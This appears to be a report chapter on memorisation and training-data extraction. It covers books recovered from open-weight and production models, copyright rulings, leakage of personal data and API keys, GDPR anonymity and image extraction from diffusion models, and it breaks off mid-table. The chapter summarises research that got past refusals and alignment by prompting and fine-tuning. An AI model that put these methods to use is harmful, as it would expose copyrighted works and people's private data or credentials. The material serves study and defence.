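The number of queries needed to recover a passage varies enormously between books and between models. Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured this variation for 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated titles that Meta and other developers used as training data.

### Books in open-weight models

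As in the later census of four books, the researchers divided each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that a model, given the first 50, would reproduce the last 50 (the suffix) exactly. Each window began ten characters after the previous one, because a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another nearby. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows. The researchers counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extractable suffix.

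A probability of 0.1% for 50 tokens is equivalent to about 87% per token, so the threshold is strict. The census used much lower thresholds because it also counted memorised text that nobody could extract in practice.

Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model in the study, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, and often little came out beyond the copyright notice. The researchers chose half of the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including many bestsellers, so the sample probably contains a larger share of heavily memorised books than Books3 as a whole.

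A few books were very different. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books. It gives coverage at two stricter thresholds:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
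| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on both books. Over 43% of *Harry Potter* lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time when given the preceding 50 tokens.

A low average can hide extensive memorisation of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages tested from Books3, yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Defendants in copyright cases often cite such low averages to argue that memorisation is a rare bug.

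Models of similar size also differed widely. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3. Meta trained every generation of Llama on Books3, yet newer models usually memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size. How much of a book a model memorises therefore depends heavily on the developer's other training choices, not only on whether the book was in the training data.

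Longer prompts extracted more text, as they had from GPT-Neo. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But some sections of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold at every prompt length.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same test on Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 completed only widely quoted passages from the Coates book, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

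### A whole book from its opening words

To obtain a book this way, someone would already need half of it to use as prompts. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B by supplying no more of the text than the first few words of chapter one.

Their program used beam search to generate a short stretch of text, added it to the prompt and repeated the process, dropping the oldest text as the prompt filled up. After the first few thousand tokens, the prompt contained only text that the model had written. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and the only other help the program gave was to insert the next chapter's number so that the model would continue.

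The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. On a scale where 1 means identical, its similarity to the original was 0.992. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics. The model sometimes skipped a one-line paragraph, but it then carried on with the rest of the book.

The researchers needed only a few attempts to find settings that worked. Beam search makes no random choices, so anyone with the same setup should get the same text. The researchers call the case extreme and unrepresentative of most books they tested. The extraction also required control over how the model chooses tokens, which companies do not offer to users of their production models.

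### Early attacks on ChatGPT

Production models have safeguards that the Llama models in these tests lacked. After the main training, companies train a model further to behave like a helpful assistant and to refuse certain requests, which is called alignment or safety training. Many also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

In 2023, these measures seemed to work well. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, with random snippets of text, much as they had done with the open models. Only 0.02% of the tokens it generated belonged to 50-token passages found in their 9 TB collection of public text. For a related OpenAI model that was not a chatbot, the figure was about 0.85%.

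The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its chatbot style and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. About 3% of the tokens it output were now training data, 150 times the earlier rate. For about $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems and the abstract of a *Nature* paper. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, had just over 4,000. The researchers estimated that a larger budget would have yielded more than ten times as much.

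This attack is now mainly of historical interest. It did not work on any other production model that Nasr and colleagues tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. But it showed that a low rate of leakage under one attack can badly understate how much a model has memorised. The first test alone would have suggested that ChatGPT had memorised less than OPT-1.3B, a small and relatively weak open-weight model.

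*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) later described two attacks that undo a model's alignment, one of which uses fine-tuning. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other proprietary models.

### Books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether anyone could get a long text out of a production model, a question the work above left open. They ran their tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

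The researchers first gave each model a short opening from a book and checked whether it could roughly continue the text. If it could, they asked it repeatedly for more, supplying nothing else from the book. They stopped when the model refused or reached the end, or when they hit a fixed limit on queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request directly, but the researchers had to circumvent refusals by the other two models.

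Long outputs rarely match a book exactly from start to finish, and a model that writes about the same characters and events will produce some short matches by chance. The researchers therefore measured near-verbatim recall, which counts only long matches:

1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, and that occur in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
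3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book.

If a model gets 70 words right, changes one and gets the next 45 right, the measure counts all 115 correct words. It does not count a lone run of 60 words, although that is well above the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 38 words. It also misses passages that the model produces out of order, so it probably understates how much text the model reproduced.

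For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were as follows:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book was exceptional. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books under US copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. They had chosen most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the models would probably reproduce less of a typical book. Extraction failed in the first phase on all four models for two novels, *The Duchess War* and one published in July 2025, after the models' training data had been collected. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced whole books: *Harry Potter*, *1984* and two that are out of copyright,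 *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700. A model can also follow a book's plot closely and still score zero. GPT-4.1 retold the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the same characters and a similar fight, but no passage was close enough to the original wording to count. Such retellings are not extraction, but they may matter in copyright law, which also covers some copying that is not word for word.

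The figures cannot be used to rank the four companies, because each comes from a single run with settings that the researchers adjusted separately for each model to get as much text as possible. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, which may behave differently. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by late November 2025. When the researchers checked again on 9 December, 90 days after notifying the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

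### What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning gives a customer another way to weaken a company's safeguards. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of scenes from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, so any wording the models reproduced from those books had to come from their original training.

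In the main experiment, the models were fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, yet they reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, including unbroken passages of over 460 words. For some books, the reproduced passages covered 85 to 90% of the text.

Those percentages are not comparable with near-verbatim recall, because coverage here includes every word in a matching run of at least five words. Many five-word phrases are common English, and they had many chances to match because the researchers generated 100 versions of each scene and compared every version with the entire book. For a 100,000-word novel divided into 400-word scenes, that comes to about 10 million words of output. Cooper and colleagues had criticised earlier studies that counted overlaps without measuring how many would occur by chance.

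Liu and colleagues scored the test books against unrelated books, and against text generated for those books, and report that chance matches fell well below their results. They also removed phrases that had appeared in the summaries. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% coverage under the same procedure, and no matching passage was longer than 26 words.

A more informative check is their breakdown by length, which assigns each covered word to the longest matching run that contains it:

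| Length of matching run | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| *Average coverage of a book* | *48.5%* | *35.2%* |

About three-quarters of the coverage in the Murakami experiment therefore came from runs too short to be good evidence of memorisation on their own. Average coverage was 48.5%, so runs of 50 words or more made up roughly 3% of a typical book. That is far below the headline figures, but chance cannot plausibly explain runs of that length.

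As with the open-weight models, a few books account for much of the effect. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* in runs of at least 50 words, so the evidence that it memorised these books does not depend on short phrases.

The choice of fine-tuning author made little difference, as five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave much the same results as Murakami. Another experiment compared three sets of fine-tuning data on a single book, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, recovered about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-written stories raised the five-word score only slightly and recovered almost no long passages, so practice at expanding summaries does not explain the effect. Liu and colleagues think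 Woolf's novels work because the models' original training had already included them, and training on them again reactivates other text learned at that stage. But the machine-written stories also differ from novels in style, and a test on one book cannot show whether style or prior exposure explains the result.

The models often produced a different passage from the one the summary described. In GPT-4o, 39.9% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from elsewhere in the same book, usually from a scene with similar content. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A company that fine-tunes a model on books it has licensed could therefore publish another author's sentences without asking the model for them.

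The three models also tended to reproduce the same books, and even the same words within them, which suggests that their developers used much of the same training data. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections totalling about 8 trillion tokens for the longest recovered passages, to find out whether the models had learned from complete books or from extracts quoted online. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% were still missing when the search ignored punctuation and capitals. Most of the long passages are therefore available online in some form, which weakens the case that the models learned from complete books. They also note that 80 of the 81 test books appear in Books3 or in another pirated library, Library Genesis. That makes complete copies a plausible source but does not prove that any of these developers used them.

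### Does safety training remove memorised text?

In principle, safety training might erase memorised text or merely stop a model from producing it. With a closed model, outsiders usually cannot tell which, because they never see the model as it was before that training. But Meta published both the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and the version it had trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues measured the same books at each stage:

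| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage (runs of five words or more) |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The Murakami novels do not contain the test books, so the fine-tuned model must have retained most of the recovered text throughout. The same pattern held for two French novels, although all the fine-tuning was in English. Some of the gap between the first and last rows may be text that the model had lost or that this method failed to extract.

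The results for GPT-4.1 support the same conclusion. In the main experiments, the model always refused to continue at some point in the first chapter or at its end. Ahmed and colleagues recovered further text when they started again from the opening of each later chapter, so a refusal does not show that the model has memorised nothing more.

It is not surprising that memorised text survives safety training, which rewards a model for good answers in conversation and does not target the thousands of passages the model could recite. Even the unlearning methods that Huang and colleagues tested, which do target particular passages, mostly just blocked one way of prompting for the text.

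Safety training mainly hides memorised text, but this still reduces leakage. Before anyone found an effective attack prompt, ChatGPT produced about a fortieth as much training text as the related non-chatbot model, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning produced no long matches. Someone using these models for ordinary writing would rarely have seen a long memorised passage. The protection is much weaker against someone deliberately trying to extract one, and testing known attacks cannot rule out a better attack later.

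Companies can also limit access to fine-tuning. OpenAI plans to restrict self-serve fine-tuning from January 2027, which should make attacks like this one harder to carry out on its models. Companies cannot restrict fine-tuning of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Whether the text is gone or only hidden also matters in copyright law. If the weights themselves count as a copy of a book, a developer might infringe copyright by distributing the model, even if nobody extracts the book. Cooper and colleagues point out that each download of an open-weight model could then be a separate infringing distribution, and that US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. Training in a country with permissive laws would also give the developer less protection. Liu and colleagues argue that making such a model available elsewhere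 would bring the copies under the law of each country it reached.

Courts have disagreed on whether text memorised by a model counts as a reproduction under copyright law. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Meese reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) that the court held both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics shown to users to be reproductions. The court also found that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the training itself.

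OpenAI agreed that it had trained on the lyrics but denied that this amounted to copying. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court relied on research into memorisation and on the fact that very simple questions about a song were enough to produce its lyrics. It considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that represented each song.

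OpenAI decided to appeal. Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected the appeal to centre on whether memorisation inside a model counts as reproduction (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*). In May 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* still listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The Munich Regional Court took the same view in July 2026 in a second GEMA case, against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in an altered and slightly degraded form. The English High Court had reached the opposite result in November 2025, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because the model did not store them.

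In India, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to restrain OpenAI while its copyright case continued. The court refused on 24 July 2026 and found that OpenAI's storage of ANI's works was not infringement, according to Prasad's *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement* (2026). The judge considered training on those works to be "fair dealing", according to Kishor's *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* (2026). The order was interim, so the final judgment could differ.

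US courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights contain a copy. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training language models on books could be fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission. Both noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Such evidence would have been hard to find for at least one of the books, *Sandman Slim*, because the Llama models had memorised almost none of it.

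The *New York Times* case, now combined with suits by other publishers and by book authors, is still undecided. On 29 October 2026, while Judge Sidney Stein was considering whether OpenAI's and Microsoft's training was fair use, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag submitted a brief arguing that the court should look at what models ordinarily produce. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag considers it mostly irrelevant that determined researchers can extract fragments.

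Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a law professor, think extraction could matter more than that. In 2015, when an appeals court approved Google's scanning of books for a search engine, it took into account that Google kept the scans secure. They argue that if users can easily get long passages out of a model, the developer's poor security should count against fair use.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract" that work. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The test is narrower than the technical definition that Cooper and Grimmelmann proposed in 2024, which includes memorised text that no known prompt elicits. Lemley and Cooper find the likely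 result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

Under such a test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it can reproduce from the first few words, but not of *Sandman Slim*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be harder to judge, because the researchers had to overcome its refusals and spend about $120 to extract a book, far more than a copy would cost.

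## Can personal data and credentials be extracted?

Private details that appear on a single web page, such as a phone number, are probably mostly safe from a general-purpose model, because models with up to 6.9 billion parameters rarely memorise an arbitrary passage verbatim after training on it once. By contrast, the books that models reproduce best are famous ones, with copies and quotations all over the web. The risk to private data is higher when a secret has spread without its owner's knowledge, as when programmers copy code that contains a password, or when a company trains a model repeatedly on a small set of private records.

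### How a secret differs from a famous passage

Personal data and credentials must be reproduced exactly, unlike a page of a novel, because one wrong digit makes a phone number a different number. Secrets are also far too short for the usual test of memorisation, which requires a match of 50 tokens. A shorter match is stronger evidence of memorisation the harder it would have been for the model to guess. An email address made from a person's name and employer is easy to guess from a page that mentions both. A string of 30 random letters and digits has about 179 bits of entropy, so a model that outputs a real one has almost certainly memorised it.

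An attacker usually cannot make that comparison, because an invented phone number looks just like a real one. Even when a model leaks real details, they may be hard to pick out among many false ones.

Developers have found few leaks of this kind in their own audits. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open-weight models, found no highly sensitive personal data in the models' output. Less sensitive personal data appeared in 0.00026% of the memorised text. This average does not show how the models would respond to someone seeking a particular person's details.

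### Recalling a detail and linking it to a person

A model may reproduce a phone number when prompted with the text that preceded it in training, yet fail to give the number when asked for it by the owner's name. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, call the first ability memorisation and the second association. They found that models leak personal details through memorisation but are poor at linking them to their owners, so the risk to any particular person was low. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) extended the tests to more model sizes and found that association was strong for commonsense facts but weaker for email addresses.

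*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks by what the attacker already knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and wants any real personal details. In reconstruction, the attacker has the surrounding text and wants the missing detail. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates, which makes the task much easier. Picking one of 100 candidates takes less than 7 bits of information from the model, whereas recovering an unknown ten-digit number takes about 33.

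Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested reconstruction on seven open-weight models. They collected Twitter handles, email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in The Pile, gave each model the 200 tokens before each detail and counted exact completions. Three of the models gave these results:

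| Model | Handles (of 9,005) | Email addresses (of 4,695) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1% | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.6% | 7.0% | 9.5% |

Nazare and colleagues conclude that handles leak most and phone numbers least. The raw counts follow that order for six of the seven models (Llama 3.2 3B leaked more phone numbers than email addresses), but the researchers tested three times as many handles as phone numbers. As a share of the details tested, phone numbers leaked most from these three models.

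The study gives no comparable figures for pages outside the models' training data, so some of the correct answers may be email addresses a model guessed from a name or handles it copied from earlier on the page. It is also unclear whether Llama and Qwen trained on these pages.

When the researchers reworded the English prompts but kept their meaning, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many correct handles and email addresses. Faithful translation reduced the number less in the multilingual models. Llama 3.2 3B produced 91% as many correct handles from Italian prompts as from English ones, although a web search for a sample of the translations found no copies online. GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, produced at most 17% as many email addresses from translated prompts as from the English ones.

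The models therefore relied heavily on the structure and detail of the original passage. A simple question about a named person preserves even less of that passage than a paraphrase does, which fits the earlier finding that association is weak. Wrong answers were also common. GPT-J wrote email addresses in 2,811 of its completions of the French prompts, but only 121 of those contained the right one.

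### Access keys in code models

An access key, or API key, is a secret string that a program sends to an online service to identify the customer. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys in their code, and developers of language models train on large amounts of public code.

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on code containing valid keys, 100 from each of five services. Their simulated attacker saw only the models' text output and prompted them with altered versions of the code. The attacker kept the answers that had the right format and trained a second model on them. The attacker could see this second model's probabilities, and so could search it for more candidates and filter out those with suspiciously repetitive characters.

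The table gives the average number of keys recovered out of 100. The baseline takes the fine-tuned model's most likely completion:

| Fine-tuned model | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

The simplest attack accounts for most of the leakage. Results varied greatly by service. The new method recovered 65 of the 100 Google keys from Llama 3, but only 17 of the 100 OpenAI keys.

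Most of the plausible candidate keys were false. When the prompts changed the original code least, between 2% and 24% were real, depending on the service. For DeepSeek and Google keys, that share fell as the changes grew. A thief could still find the real keys by trying each candidate on the service, so a low success rate is more dangerous for access keys than for phone numbers.

### Why fine-tuning on private records raises the risk

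A company that adapts a model to its own customers usually has little data, so each record makes up a much larger share of the training data than it would in a web-scale corpus. The company may also train on the records several times, and no later training weakens what the model has memorised. The canary research showed the same contrast between small and large datasets, as some models trained on one Enron employee's emails leaked card numbers, but exposure in Smart Compose stayed low.

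Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 public dialogues to make a booking assistant. The dialogues contain about 1.5 million tokens, one ten-millionth of the 15 trillion that a large general model might train on. At each turn, the assistant writes a structured record of what the customer wants, such as the day of a train journey and the number of travellers. A preference the customer gives in the first of ten turns normally stays in the record for the other nine, so it appears in the training data ten times.

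The attacker in this study could read the model's token probabilities. In the untargeted attack, the prompt contained only the phrase that opens a record. Of the distinct records that plain sampling produced, 14.4% matched the training data. Ranking the records by perplexity raised the match rate to 26% among the top 100, and ranking them by a new score that corrects for generic records raised it to 42%.

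These figures overstate the loss of privacy. An extracted record counted as correct even if it reproduced only part of a training record, and correct records contained about two details on average. Many customers want a train on a Friday for two people, so a model could produce that record without having memorised anyone's booking.

In the targeted attack, the researchers supplied the opening of a real training record and asked for the rest. In the best case, over 70% of the 100 highest-ranked results were correct. A real attacker would first have to learn the opening from another source. Longer openings at first made the attack less accurate, because long records occur late in a conversation and so repeat less often. Accuracy improved again once the opening contained more than six details.

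### Location histories

A model that predicts where people will go next has to learn private information. Unlike the digits of a phone number, a person's home and workplace help the model predict that person's next journey, so a developer cannot delete them as irrelevant details.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, trained several types of prediction model on three public datasets from China and Japan, using 2,000 three-day location histories from each. They compared each history with unseen ones from people who moved in a similar pattern between different places. If a model had learned only the general patterns, about 10% of the training histories should have ranked in the top tenth of their comparison group. For a simple LSTM, the figures were 21.8% in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 88.9% in the Japanese dataset. (The researchers chose the most typical history in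 each group for training, which may have raised these figures somewhat.)

In the Shenzhen data, models most strongly memorised the trajectories of people with regular routines. These people return to the same places often, which probably has the same effect as repetition in text. A planted canary, in this case one random trajectory, was a poor guide to the risk because a model's score on it did not consistently match how strongly the model had memorised real trajectories.

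Kouam and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a history and used the model's probabilities to search for the rest. Strongly memorised histories generally took fewer attempts to recover, though the link was weaker in some datasets. In another simulation, the attacker knew someone's home and looked for their workplace, with similar results.

### How one person's data affects another's

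In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues tested whether training on some people's details changes what a model leaks about others. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 model on the result. They then prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

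A model fine-tuned on half of the addresses leaked 57 of them, while one fine-tuned on all of them leaked 283. Addresses already in the data also leaked more when others were added. About 7.5 times as many addresses from the first tenth of the data leaked when the model was fine-tuned on the other nine tenths as well.

Removing addresses from the training data could expose others. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the prompts. New addresses appeared, and the prompts stopped producing more only after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Five models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses, so random variation in training does not explain the effect. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability.

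Overlapping names seem to explain part of this. Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text containing similar names. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases, and when they removed the overlapping text and retrained, the model produced only 10 of them. Many addresses follow the same pattern, so the model may have pieced some of them together instead of recalling them, though this would make little difference to their owners. A company that deletes one customer's data on request should test the retrained model, because it may now leak another customer's.

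### What was shown on deployed services?

Almost all of these results come from models that the researchers had trained themselves, or from open-weight models prompted with text that may have been in their training data:

| Study | Models attacked | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Three models fine-tuned on access keys | Text output and altered training code |
| Nazare and colleagues | Seven open-weight models | Text output and the 200 tokens before each detail |
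| Zhang and colleagues | One model fine-tuned on bookings | Token probabilities and, in the targeted attack, part of the record |
| Kouam and colleagues | Models trained on location histories | Probabilities and part of the person's movements |
| Borkar and colleagues | Models fine-tuned on email addresses | Text output and unrelated web text |

Only Zhao and colleagues also tried commercial systems. They show six keys obtained from GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-27B, each of which they found on the code-sharing site GitHub. Random strings of this length would not match by chance, so the models had probably memorised them. But the keys were already public, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not test whether they still worked. Some may have been expired keys or dummy ones that programmers had copied from each other. The researchers report no success rate for these systems.

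The risk is therefore best established for models fine-tuned on private data, especially when the attacker already has some of the surrounding text. General-purpose models can also leak personal details, as GPT-2 did. However, none of these five studies shows anyone obtaining a chosen person's unpublished details from a deployed service.

### When is a model anonymous under EU law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. Whether it applies to a trained model therefore depends partly on what information someone could extract from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, considered this question at the request of the Irish regulator.

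Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. A model designed to supply personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

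Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can use may need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. The opinion sets no numerical threshold, but a low average rate of leakage would not be enough, because the test applies to each person.

The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that test covered. Its list of possible tests includes membership inference and the regurgitation of training data. A company would need to consider both, because Liu and colleagues proved that a low risk of one does not guarantee a low risk of the other.

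If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. If the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes later use unlawful too.

The opinion relies on 2014 guidance that the EDPB plans to replace. In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft for public consultation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another under the draft, depending on what each could realistically do with it. A model might then count as anonymous for a customer who can only query it, but not for the developer, who also has the weights and training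 data.

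## Do image generators and other models leak training examples too?

The attacks described so far recover text, but people have also extracted training images from image generators, most of which are diffusion models. Developers train these models by adding random noise to images and having the model learn to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a caption.

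### Why a perfect denoiser would only make copies

Training minimises the average squared error of the network's guesses. The best guess by that standard is a weighted average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, and in training the only candidates are the training images. For a noisy image y with noise of variance σ², the ideal output is therefore

ideal output = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

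Here the xᵢ are the training images, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between two images. While the noise is strong, many training images have similar weights and the output is a blur. As the noise falls, the weight shifts to the nearest training image, and by the last step the output is a training image. Suppose there are only two training images, and the squared distance to one is 4 less than to the other. Their weights are 55% and 45% when σ² is 10, and 98% and 2% when σ² is 0.5.

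Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast diffusion models with classifiers, which can generalise even when they fit every training label. A diffusion model at the exact minimum of its training loss can only produce copies of its training images. Real generators make new pictures, so they must stay well short of that minimum.

### Photographs from Stable Diffusion

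Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, adapted the GPT-2 attack to images. Their main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model with 890 million parameters and 160 million training images. They only submitted captions and looked at the resulting pictures, but they used the public training set to choose the captions:

1. Convert every training image into a list of 512 numbers with CLIP, a network that gives similar images similar numbers, and use the lists to find near-duplicates.
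2. Take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generate 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total.
3. Divide each picture into 16 tiles. Treat two pictures as near-identical only if even their least similar pair of matching tiles is close.
4. Flag a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures are all near-identical to one another.

Images generated from different noise should differ, so close matches between them suggest memorisation. Matching outputs also suggested memorisation in the DNA model Evo 2. Comparing images tile by tile avoids false matches between those that share only a grey background.

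The researchers then compared the flagged pictures with the training images. A strict distance rule identified 94 copies, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, even though these captions were the most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the researchers had looked for duplicated images. In 58% of the copies, the main subject was a recognisable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters. A new but lifelike portrait of Barack Obama did not count as a copy, because it matched no particular photograph.

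The same method found 23 memorised images among the 1,000 most duplicated in the training data of Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. This rate of 2.3% is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, because Imagen's top 1,000 captions are easier targets than Stable Diffusion's top 350,000. A test on unusual images is more informative. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which occurred once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

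### Comparison with GANs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading image generators before diffusion models. One network generates images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator might be less likely to copy training images because it never receives them as input and learns only from the other network's feedback.

To compare the two approaches, the researchers generated about a million images from each of seven published models trained on CIFAR-10. At this small size, any blue sky is close to many others, so they counted an image as a copy only if its nearest training image was unusually close compared with the 50 nearest. FID measures how far a set of generated images differs from real ones, and lower is better:

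| Model | Type | Training images recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
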